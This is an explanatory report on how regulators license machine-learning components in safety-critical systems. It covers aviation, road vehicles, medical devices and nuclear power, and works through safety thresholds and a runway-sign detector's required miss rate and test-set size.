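# Evaluating AI Systems for Safety-Critical Licensing

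## What a regulator decides, and why learned systems are hard to assess

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include aircraft controls, car brakes, radiotherapy machines and reactor protection systems, and most need official permission before use. Regulators first developed their approval methods for machinery, and later for software that engineers write line by line. Manufacturers now also want approval for components whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that recognises objects in camera images, but the older methods only partly fit these components.

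*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) contains a small case of this kind, a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is about to taxi into a closed area. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a No Entry sign. Further software looks at twelve results together, and if enough of them are positive, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft rolls about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, so the detector has little more than a second to recognise a sign 85 metres away. The aviation authority has to decide whether the system is safe enough to fly with, mostly on evidence that the manufacturer produced.

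The amount of evidence required depends on what happens when the alert fails. In Pai's case, the pilot is still looking out for signs and the camera is an extra layer of protection, so the safety analysis rates a failure as minor and allows one in a thousand flight hours. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) compares two uses of a similar network. As a pilot aid, the network needs only the lowest level of development rigour, but it needs one of the two highest if its output feeds a system that steers the aircraft by itself. The network may be identical in both uses, so the authority approves it for a particular use.

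### Hazards, failures and licences

A hazard, which aviation engineers call a failure condition, is a state of the system that can lead to injury or death. Here it is an aircraft approaching a closed area with no warning to the crew. A failure is any departure from what the system should do, including losing a function, as when a camera goes dead, and performing it wrongly, which is called a malfunction, as when the camera and network are both running but the network does not recognise the sign. Pai found that an earlier safety analysis of the same system had counted the missing alert as a loss of function, and corrected it, because an alert can go missing while all the equipment is running normally. This kind of mistake is easy to make with learned systems, and a self-test that looks for broken parts will not detect such a malfunction.

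Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in defining safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe system may still carry some risk. In this report, a licence is any official permission to put a system into safety-critical use, including certification, type approval and premarket clearance.

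The learned component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training, together with the processing directly around it. In the runway case, it consists of the software that prepares the images, the network, and the check across twelve results. Pai includes the check because it determines whether the component still detects a sign that the network misses in one image. If the network misses a sign in one frame but finds it in the next ten, the component has still detected it.

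Developers divide their examples into three sets. Training data are images with the right answer attached, and an algorithm uses them to adjust the network's numerical settings, its weights, until the outputs match the answers. Validation data serve to compare versions and to decide when to stop training. Test data stay out of the process until the end, and the error rate on them is an estimate of how the network will do on images it has never received. The estimate is only as good as the separation. A team that tries forty versions and keeps whichever scores best on the test set has turned that set into more validation data, and the winning score will be too flattering. (Safety engineers use "validation" for something else, namely checking that a system's requirements are the right ones, and the two professions regularly confuse each other with it.)

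### How engineers assess conventional software

In a conventional assessment, analysts list the hazards and rate their severity. From these they derive requirements for the whole system, then for each piece of software, until each requirement is precise enough for a programmer to write code that meets it. Suppose the runway controller must send its alert within half a second of a confirmed sign. A reviewer can find the hazard behind this requirement, the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and can trace the links between them in either direction. This makes it easy to spot code that meets no requirement and requirements that have no test. Testers also record which parts of the code their tests have run, since a branch that no test has reached may contain an unnoticed fault.

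None of this yields a failure rate. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately leave out failure probabilities and instead require a rigorous process, with more rigour where the consequences of failure are graver. The resulting confidence is called development assurance. Hardware must also meet a numerical target, because parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, so its faults come from mistakes in specifying or writing it, which the reviews are meant to find and remove.

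### Where the chain breaks

An engineer can require a sign detector to "detect No Entry signs at up to 85 metres", but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up such a sign in low sun, in rain, or half behind a baggage cart. That is why engineers train a network instead. Locherer and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the missing specification of which input should give which output. The training examples stand in for that specification, so if they contain no signs in snow, the specification omits that case, and no reviewer will find the omission by reading documents.

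Requirements are also harder to trace in a learned system. No identifiable group of weights handles signs in rain, because the same weights contribute to nearly every answer, so a reviewer can't link that requirement to a specific part of the network. The record of which code the tests have run also loses most of its value, because a single picture exercises almost all of the code in an ordinary image network. One test can reach full coverage and show almost nothing about whether the network works. Repairs are harder as well. A programmer who corrects a faulty line can usually show what else depends on it, but adding the missing snow pictures and retraining will shift weights throughout the network, which may then miss signs that it used to find.

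EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly told a conference of aviation authorities that passing requirements down from system to component may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour, which "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. The agency proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025.

Much of the old method still applies. The hazard analysis does not depend on how a component works inside, and the controller, the hardware and the code that runs the network's arithmetic can all go through the usual process. Pai points out that a static model, one that has stopped learning, gives the same response to the same input every time. But the network is hard to assess because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will get a wrong response, and everyone involved expects some such inputs to remain.

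Pai therefore gives the learned component a numerical failure target in addition to a level of development rigour. It may seem odd to speak of the probability that a deterministic program fails, but the chance lies in the inputs:

P(failure) = Σₓ Pr(x) · w(x)

Here Pr(x) is how often input x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The sum is the model's error rate in use. Conventional software can be described the same way, since its faults also appear only on certain inputs. But engineers are expected to remove any dangerous fault they know of in ordinary code, while a trained model goes into service with a residual error rate, and somebody has to judge whether that rate is low enough.

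### Four ways in which behaviour changes with data

The common complaint that a learned system's behaviour "changes with data" covers four situations, which raise different problems for a regulator.

A model depends on the data it was trained on, so two suppliers can start from the same written requirement and network design and end up with sign detectors that fail on different signs. Test results therefore apply only to the set of weights that was tested, and the assessor has to examine the training data as well as the finished product.

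After approval, the maker may retrain the model, perhaps with pictures from newly served airports. Each version is fixed while the aircraft flies, but the authority has not assessed the retrained version, and someone must work out which earlier test results still apply to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree with it in advance on some changes of this kind.

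A model can also keep learning in use, adjusting its weights from what the camera records on each trip. Two aircraft that left the factory with identical software may then come to behave differently, so the authority has no fixed system to test. Pai's analysis excludes such models. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, calls for outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", but Locherer and colleagues note that neither it nor the EU's AI Act defines the term. It covers very few products if it means learning in use, but nearly every learned safety component if it includes anything trained on data.

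Finally, the inputs can change while the model stays the same, which changes Pr(x) in the formula above but not w(x). For example, a detector might miss 1 per cent of signs on dry days and 20 per cent on wet ones (invented figures). It would miss about 2 per cent of all signs at an airport where 5 per cent of encounters happen in the wet, and nearly 7 per cent where 30 per cent do. A licence therefore has to state an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system may work and how often each occurs. Engineers use the term drift when the inputs shift after approval, or when the right answer for a given input changes because airports adopt a new sign.

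### Who decides, and on whose tests

Sectors differ in who weighs the evidence and at what point.

| Sector | Who decides | When | On whose tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA in the EU, the Federal Aviation Administration in the US | Before a new aircraft type or a major change enters service | The applicant's, some of them with the authority watching |
| Road vehicles | EU: a national approval authority. US: the maker certifies its own vehicles; some states issue permits for driverless operation | EU: before sale. US: federal regulators act mainly after sale, through recalls | EU: an official test service's and the maker's. US: the maker's |
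| Medical devices | US: the FDA. EU: a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised | Before sale, for most devices above the lowest risk class | The maker's, including clinical data |
| Nuclear power | The national nuclear regulator | Before construction, before operation and before major safety changes | The operator's and its suppliers', with some check calculations by the regulator |

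In every row the applicant supplies most of the evidence. An authority seldom has the means to build its own test set of runway signs or chest scans, so much of its work is judging whether someone else's tests were the right ones. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask early on what documents, audit access and expertise they will need, and what they should leave to an independent assessor. For automated cars, a United Nations regulation adds a review of the maker's safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

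### How the EU AI Act reaches these products

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a common set of requirements for "high-risk" systems to the sectoral ones. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI system is high-risk under the product rules if it is a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The maker must then manage risk, control data quality, produce technical documentation, provide for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no failure rate for any of these requirements. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing High-Risk Systems* that terms such as appropriate accuracy or sufficient robustness need interpreting for each use. The Act therefore does not settle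 how accurate or robust a given system must be, which is the hardest part of the judgement.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to define a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. A cockpit alert about closed taxiways would seem to qualify on its purpose alone, even though it only assists the pilot.

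How directly the requirements apply depends on which section of Annex I lists the sector's law. Medical devices are in Section A, so the high-risk requirements apply to them in full and form part of the assessment that the device needs anyway, though the Commission may remove individual duties where device law already gives equal protection. Cars are in Section B, so the requirements do not bind the maker directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes further rules for the sector. Aviation works the same way. Its entry in Section B covers only unmanned aircraft, but changes to the EU's basic aviation law extend the Commission's duty to AI safety components in general, so the AI Act's requirements would apply to the runway camera through aviation rules. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the joint approval procedure that Locherer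 and colleagues describe is therefore out of date. Nuclear plants are in neither section. If the Act applies to them, it is probably through Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses that includes safety components in the supply of electricity.

The high-risk requirements have also been delayed. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, a year later than first planned, and from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker may keep selling new units of the same model. The amended article contains no test for whether retraining on new data is a significant design change, a question that will matter a great deal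 to makers of learned components.

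## How safe is safe enough

The AI Act sets no failure rate, so each sector's regulator still has to decide how much risk a licensed system may carry. A risk is acceptable only if someone entitled to judge it is willing to accept it, and car-industry definitions differ on who that is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes a definition of unreasonable risk based on "valid societal moral concepts", and one of acceptable risk that also requires the developer to accept the risk. The paper objects that such definitions seem to give developers too much say.

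Regulators have three main standards. They can set an absolute limit on the failure rate, compare the system with a human or an existing product, or require the maker to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Many rules combine these standards.

### An absolute rate

The best-known absolute rate is aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. It applies to catastrophic failures, meaning those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Official guidance describes these in words first: they must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. The computer scientist Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, derives the number from that description. Take a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

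100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Suppose the hazard analysis finds ten possible catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, 100 in all. If the fleet is to complete its 10⁷ hours without a catastrophe, the 100 failures together may occur at a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁷ per hour. An equal share for each is

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure is only as exact as its assumptions. If all 100 failures occurred at the full permitted rate, the expected number of catastrophes would be one over the fleet's lifetime, and fifty for a type with 5,000 aircraft flying the same hours. The guidance presents the number as an aid to engineering judgement. Less severe failures are allowed to be more frequent. Rushby gives 10⁻⁵ for "major" failures and, by interpolation, 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones. The runway-sign alert, whose failure is minor, was allowed 10⁻³.

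A footnote in the 2022 text of the EU's regulation on driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing them to market. Aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ is a hundred times lower, but it applies to each of a hundred possible failures, while the road figure covers all deaths. The total for the hundred aircraft failures is also 10⁻⁷ per hour, although any one of them may kill everyone on board.

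The road figure comes from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it is a comparison with existing traffic, expressed as a rate. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

### Comparison with human drivers

Other industries have long used a comparative standard known by its French acronym GAMAB, which *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) translates as "generally at least as good as". For automated cars, the usual term is positive risk balance, which means that the cars should cause less harm than human drivers do.

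Deciding which human drivers to compare a self-driving system with is difficult. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate as the benchmark, because the comparison should match the system's operating domain, include injuries, and take account of who bears the risk. Motorways, for instance, are safer per mile than other roads, so a system used only on motorways could beat the national average and still be less safe than the drivers around it. The European Transport Safety Council made a similar objection to a draft of the EU rules, arguing that decades-old national data could set the bar for automated parking so low that safety got worse.

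The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three versions of the human standard for their 2022 joint report. Of 89 responses, 27 per cent favoured "safer than the average human driver", 25 per cent "as safe as a competent and careful human driver", and 6 per cent "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident". The rest wanted variations or something else. Several respondents suggested a different comparison, such as other buses for an automated bus, or cars with the best driver assistance on the market. The commissions wanted a comparison with British drivers, since some American states and EU countries have road death rates more than four times Britain's.

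### The competent and careful driver

New UN rules on automated driving use the careful driver as their standard. UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted them with support from China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, among others. The regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale is not yet in force. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

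*Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on its own safety principles, quotes the regulation as requiring, as a general concept, a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful ...". The government considers this stricter than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The wording gives no numerical threshold. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's commentary on the draft of a companion text, notes that the draft also sets no quantitative performance requirements and leaves the maker to argue that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

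Proposed guidance on the regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept. They could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours, or both, and neither approach is presumed better.

A reference driver is a model of a person with fixed abilities. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a car doing 10 cuts in ahead of it (all figures here are invented). A model driver who takes one second to react, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, gains 10 metres on the other car before braking and a little over 8 while braking. That driver avoids a crash whenever the gap is more than about 18 metres, so the automated car must avoid one too. At shorter gaps the model driver crashes, so a crash by the automated car does not by itself breach the standard. Halving the reaction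 time lowers the limit to about 13 metres, which makes the standard much stricter.

A reference driver model's abilities can come from expert judgement or from data. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes building a reference driver from large-scale recordings of people driving in the system's intended operating domain. These recordings include careless driving, so somebody has to select from them. Under the British draft, the data should come from drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules.

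Britain favours a list of behaviours, and its draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing them with drivers good enough to train as examiners. An authority can check behaviours before it grants a licence, and members of the public in government workshops also tended to describe good driving by behaviour.

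The government expects that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is weaker for a learned system than for a person. A human driving test can be short because the examiner can assume that a candidate who notices one pedestrian will also notice another wearing a different coat. A neural network may not, so testing it against a list of behaviours requires far more cases than a human driving test.

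### Comparison with an existing product

Most medical devices that need FDA review before sale in the US go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker compares the new device with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. The new device is "substantially equivalent" if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as the predicate. A device with different characteristics can still qualify if they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

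Showing that a device is equivalent to its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, does not establish how safe the predicate was. Safety can also decline over several generations. If each new program for reading scans is allowed to miss one percentage point more tumours than its predicate, the fifth successor could miss five points more than the original, even though each one passed its comparison. An assessor can guard against this by asking for a comparison with the original device or with radiologists.

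A new kind of device has no predicate, meaning no similar device already legally on the market to compare it with. If its risk is low or moderate, the FDA can weigh its benefits and risks directly through a route called De Novo, and later products may then use it as their predicate. Software that alerts specialists to a suspected stroke on a brain scan entered the market this way in 2018.

### As low as reasonably practicable

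British safety law, including the law on nuclear plants, requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The maker or operator looks for further precautions and must adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An infrared camera that halved the number of runway signs missed at night would probably be required if it cost a thousand pounds per aircraft, and probably not if it cost a million.

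Unlike a fixed rate, ALARP gets stricter as precautions become cheaper. But it only determines whether the next precaution is required, so it cannot establish on its own that the remaining risk is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with upper limits, such as a one in 10,000 annual risk of death for members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. ALARP is also harder to apply to learned components, because a developer can nearly always collect more data and retrain, so the list of possible precautions has no obvious end.

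### Safer on average, worse for one group

In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 70 of them in cars and 30 on foot or on bicycles. Automated cars would kill 30 people in cars and 40 on foot or on bicycles. Total deaths would fall by 30 per cent, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would rise by a third.

These cars meet any standard based on total deaths, whether an absolute rate or a positive risk balance. They fail a reference-driver standard if that driver would have avoided the pedestrians, however many passengers the cars save. ALARP requires the maker to look for affordable ways to protect people outside the car, but if none exist and the risk stays below the upper limit, it tolerates the extra deaths. Substantial equivalence, like a standard based on totals, can hide harm to one group when the maker reports only pooled results. A program for reading mammograms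 could match its predicate overall and still find fewer cancers in women with dense breast tissue.

The accident-prevention charity RoSPA warned the British government that aggregate comparisons can hide such differences. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart expected the safety standard to ensure that no existing group faces greater risks than now. Under the government's weaker draft, makers only have to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The draft does not define "disproportionate", so it is unclear whether ten more deaths outside cars would be disproportionate if there were forty fewer inside them.

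Reporting results separately for each group would at least reveal the problem. The government cites figures from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, which reports that its cars have 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. None of the three groups was worse off on those figures, but the data come from one company on American roads. Smaller groups also have fewer accidents to count, so the evidence is weakest for the people a group standard is meant to protect.

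### Fewer familiar accidents, some new ones

Automated cars can prevent crashes caused by drunk or sleeping drivers, but they might also cause new ones, for example by braking hard on a motorway because of a shadow. If they prevent a hundred ordinary crashes for every one they cause in this way, they clearly succeed by the standard of a positive risk balance. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how the EU's rules and an earlier UN regulation on lane keeping would deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

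Aviation's method does not allow this kind of trade because each catastrophic failure has its own limit, but analysts can only set limits for failures they have thought of. The reference driver has a similar gap. A car that brakes for a shadow fails the comparison, since no careful human would do that, but only if the tests include that situation, and a list of scenarios drawn from human crashes probably won't. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore separates criteria for particular scenarios from "global" criteria for the system as a whole. Evaluating the global criteria requires data from actual operation, and even the argument about scenarios has to cover the risk from unknown scenarios.

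The FDA's standard is the most cautious about novelty. A device whose technology raises different questions of safety is not substantially equivalent to its predicate, even if it would do more good. It then needs another route to market, where the agency can weigh the new harm against the benefit.

### Who should choose the threshold

Tests can estimate how many people a system will kill, but they cannot determine whether that number is acceptable. If a system saved forty lives inside cars but caused ten more deaths outside them, someone accountable to the public would have to decide whether the trade was justified. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart concluded that acceptable safety is essentially a political question, best left to ministers with expert advice.

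Consultation responses differed widely on how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars should be, with proposals ranging from 5 to 75 per cent. Several developers wanted a modest threshold, because a high one would delay cars that could already save lives and would improve with use. Others thought the public would demand a much higher standard because the risk was unfamiliar and road users had not agreed to it. The commissions added that society treats deaths from bad driving as wrongs and often imprisons the driver, whereas requiring cars to be only as safe as the average human driver would mean accepting similar deaths as part of the system. Nobody argued that economic benefits would justify more road injuries.

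One objection to this view is that a political choice has little effect if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. The British government rejected a numerical target partly for this reason. Trials in Britain will be too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term, local accident records are unreliable, and collision figures arrive only after the licensing decision. The commissions had recommended a measurable standard, but they also expected it to be used mainly after deployment. They cited calculations by the RAND Corporation and the developer Mobileye that it may take billions of miles of test driving to show a statistically significant difference from human drivers. Before licensing, then, requiring a 20 per cent improvement would in practice have the same effect as requiring 25 per cent.

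Aviation has the same difficulty. According to Rushby, realistic random testing can measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, far short of 10⁻⁹, so certification relies on development assurance instead. The difficulty is real, but it does not make the choice of threshold a technical matter. When a regulator cannot measure the threshold directly, it must rely on other evidence, and the choice of evidence partly determines how strict the standard is. A minister may announce that automated cars must match a careful driver, but whoever sets the reference driver's reaction time decides which crashes the standard allows. The EU's 2022 rules leave the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, subject to the approval authority's assessment. If the threshold is a public decision, these criteria and settings need public scrutiny too.

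## From a safety target to a requirement on the model

A safety target applies to a whole system in use, for example a limit on missed alerts per flight hour. The engineers who train a neural network need a number they can measure on test images. Deriving this number from the target requires assumptions about how often dangerous situations arise and how the network's errors are spread across them. If the assumptions are wrong, the network can pass its tests while the system misses its target by a wide margin.

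### Why accuracy says little about safety

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. If one picture in a hundred from an aircraft's taxi camera contains a No Entry sign, a detector that never reports a sign is 99 per cent accurate but useless. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between false negatives, where the detector misses a sign, and false positives, where it reports a sign that isn't there. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of pictures that contain a sign, which is 100 per cent for this detector.

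Even this rate depends on conventions. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists choices that testers of automated cars must make before they can count anything. They must decide, for instance, whether a car that the detector loses for a single frame counts as a miss, and whether to allow for computing time. If they compare the output with the scene at the moment the sensor recorded it, a slow detector scores as well as a fast one, even though the traffic has moved by the time the slow one responds.

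Errors also differ in their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) grades each error by the effort it would require of the car. One measure for a missed object is how hard the car would have to brake, and the measure for a phantom object is how much speed the car would lose unnecessarily. On two public collections of driving recordings, between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues had chosen for a critical error. Two detectors with the same number of errors could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Kaul and colleagues propose the measures for finding failures worth studying, and say the measures cannot replace safety tests in which the car reacts to what it detects.

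### Why the operating domain needs frequencies

An operating domain defined as "day and night, wet and dry, up to 30 knots" lists the conditions a tester has to include, but not how much of each. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a domain by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, the distribution of their occurrences over time. The parameters cover the surroundings (such as rain and brightness), the aircraft's state (such as speed and altitude) and the health of its equipment.

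Their example is a learned component for take-off, specified for speeds up to 0.4 times the speed of sound and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There are too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the network to sea level and above, and the rest of the component has to handle take-offs below that. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the speed limit during take-off. If the designers meant to include them, the specified domain is wrong, and they may not find out until the aircraft are flying.

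We also need to know how often the conditions occur together, which can't be worked out from their separate frequencies alone. If 20 per cent of taxi operations happen in the wet and 30 per cent at night, 6 per cent happen on wet nights, provided that rain and darkness are unrelated. At an airport where it rains only at night, the figure is 20 per cent. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA therefore wants experts to review both the ranges of the parameters and how the parameters depend on each other.

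The harm from an error varies with conditions too. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a probability model of a self-driving car that meets hazards at junctions. In the model, perception failures raise the chance of a serious accident by different amounts in different road conditions. The risk could therefore rise while the overall miss rate stayed the same, if more of the misses happened where the car had trouble braking.

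### From missed alerts to missed images

EASA's guidance suggests nine steps for getting from a component's performance to safety requirements. The applicant lists the ways the component can fail, picks metrics, converts them into a probability for each failure, adds a margin for the difference between test and use, and works out how later processing changes the result. Converting metrics into probabilities is the hard step, and EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis needs further investigation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise finds only limited guidance on how to carry operating assumptions down to the learned component. A proposed third issue of the guidance, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends it to more techniques and higher levels of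 automation.

Pai starts the conversion for the runway-sign detector from the permitted rate for a malfunctioning alert, one in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the failures that can lead to a hazard, divides this allowance among the parts of the system and allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Pai assumes a four-hour flight with two No Entry signs on average, and halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

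The component has time for twelve images, and it confirms a sign if the network reports one in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore misses the sign when the network misses it in seven or more. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and assume for the moment that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

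P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are the missed ones. For p = 0.1, the chance of exactly seven misses is

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵

and the remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can serve in a component that misses one sign in 20,000. The total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a false negative rate of at most 0.1 on the test data, and at most 0.124 in use.

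These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. At an airport where each flight passes ten No Entry signs, the same allowance per flight leaves only 4 × 10⁻⁵ for each sign, and a per-image miss rate of 0.1 is no longer low enough. The choice of formula also matters. An earlier analysis of the same system used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial and permitted a miss rate of 0.19, with five detections needed for confirmation. Under the binomial formula, that component would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the allowance.

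### How many test images

The limit of 0.124 applies to the generalisation error, which is the network's average error over all the inputs it will meet in use. Where an answer can only be right or wrong, this is the same quantity as the failure probability Σₓ Pr(x) · w(x). Pai considers only images with a sign in them, so here it is the false negative rate in use. A test can only estimate it, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

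P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent test images and ε is the tolerance, the largest gap between the two rates that the developer can accept. To keep the probability of a larger gap below some small number δ, set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The measured rate may be as high as 0.1 and the true rate must not exceed 0.124, which leaves a margin of 0.024. Pai uses half of this margin as the tolerance, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. Dividing ln 2,000 (about 7.601) by 2 × 0.012² (0.000288) gives a minimum of 26,393 test images. If the network misses the sign in no more than a tenth of them, its true miss rate is at most 0.112, unless the test set was a misleading draw, which happens at most once in a thousand times. With a true rate of 0.112, the component would miss about one sign in 10,000, half of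 what the target allows.

Pai chose δ to match the safety target's order of magnitude, but the target limits how often the component misses a sign, while δ limits how often a test of this size would mislead the assessor about the network. An authority that wants more confidence needs relatively few extra images, since cutting δ to a tenth raises the number only to about 34,400. A tighter tolerance requires many more, since halving ε quadruples the number to about 105,600.

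Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of images, but this generality requires a large sample. Pai notes that other methods need fewer images if their own assumptions hold. The normal approximation, for instance, needs about 6,800 if the true rate is near 0.1. Both methods require test images that are independent and that match what the camera will capture in use. Frames from the same approach to a sign are not independent. If the developer took all 26,393 images from video, twelve per approach, they would come from only about 2,200 approaches.

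### Whether the images fail independently

The binomial formula also assumes independence, and the assumption matters even more in this formula. The twelve images, taken in little more than a second, show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle. If glare hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide the sign in the last. The table compares three ways the misses could be distributed, all of which would satisfy the limit of 0.124 per image.

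| How the misses occur | Misses per image | Signs missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.100 | 5 in 100,000 | A quarter |
| All twelve images fail in one approach in 1,000, otherwise independently | 0.101 | About 1 in 1,000 | Five times |
| All twelve images always succeed or fail together | 0.100 | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

In the last case, the vote over twelve images gives no benefit. The middle case is more realistic, and even there a little dependence is enough for the system to fail to meet the target. The sun might stand directly behind the sign in one approach out of a thousand and make the network miss it for the whole second. This would hardly change the average miss rate per image, so a test on separate images would be unlikely to reveal it.

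Research on road vehicles has found that detectors can miss objects briefly or persistently. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases in which a detector misses an object in only one frame. Voting over several images corrects such misses. But *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated, because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings.

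In one of their examples, a detector that uses laser scans loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Tracking software combines such detections over time to estimate which objects are present. If the software assumes that misses are independent and occur at a rate of 5 per cent, the estimated probability that the car still exists is about 0.11 after the third miss. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability is 0.875. Motro and Ghosh made this kind of change to a tracker, and it notably improved results with all three detectors they tried.

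The difference matters most where a long run of misses causes the accident. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers an automated car approaching a stopped one. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed one frame in ten and the misses were independent, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴, which no authority should believe.

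Pai concedes that the images are correlated and do not meet the binomial formula's conditions, but defends using the formula with two arguments. The first is that the requirements meet the target "by construction". Random failure lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong, and Pai concludes that requirements based on random failure are the tolerable worst case. This does not follow, because the requirements meet the target only if the binomial formula holds, and consistent failure is worse than random failure. A network can satisfy the per-image requirement exactly and still exceed the target 500 times over.

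The second argument is better. Pai uses the formula only to set the requirements, and insists that developers verify them on real, correlated image sequences. The requirements still include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole component, so a component whose misses cluster should fail verification. But this makes the per-image rate of 0.1 only a design goal for deciding whether a network is worth testing further. The evidence of safety has to come from testing whether the component confirms the sign over complete approaches, and a test on 26,393 separate images cannot replace that evidence.

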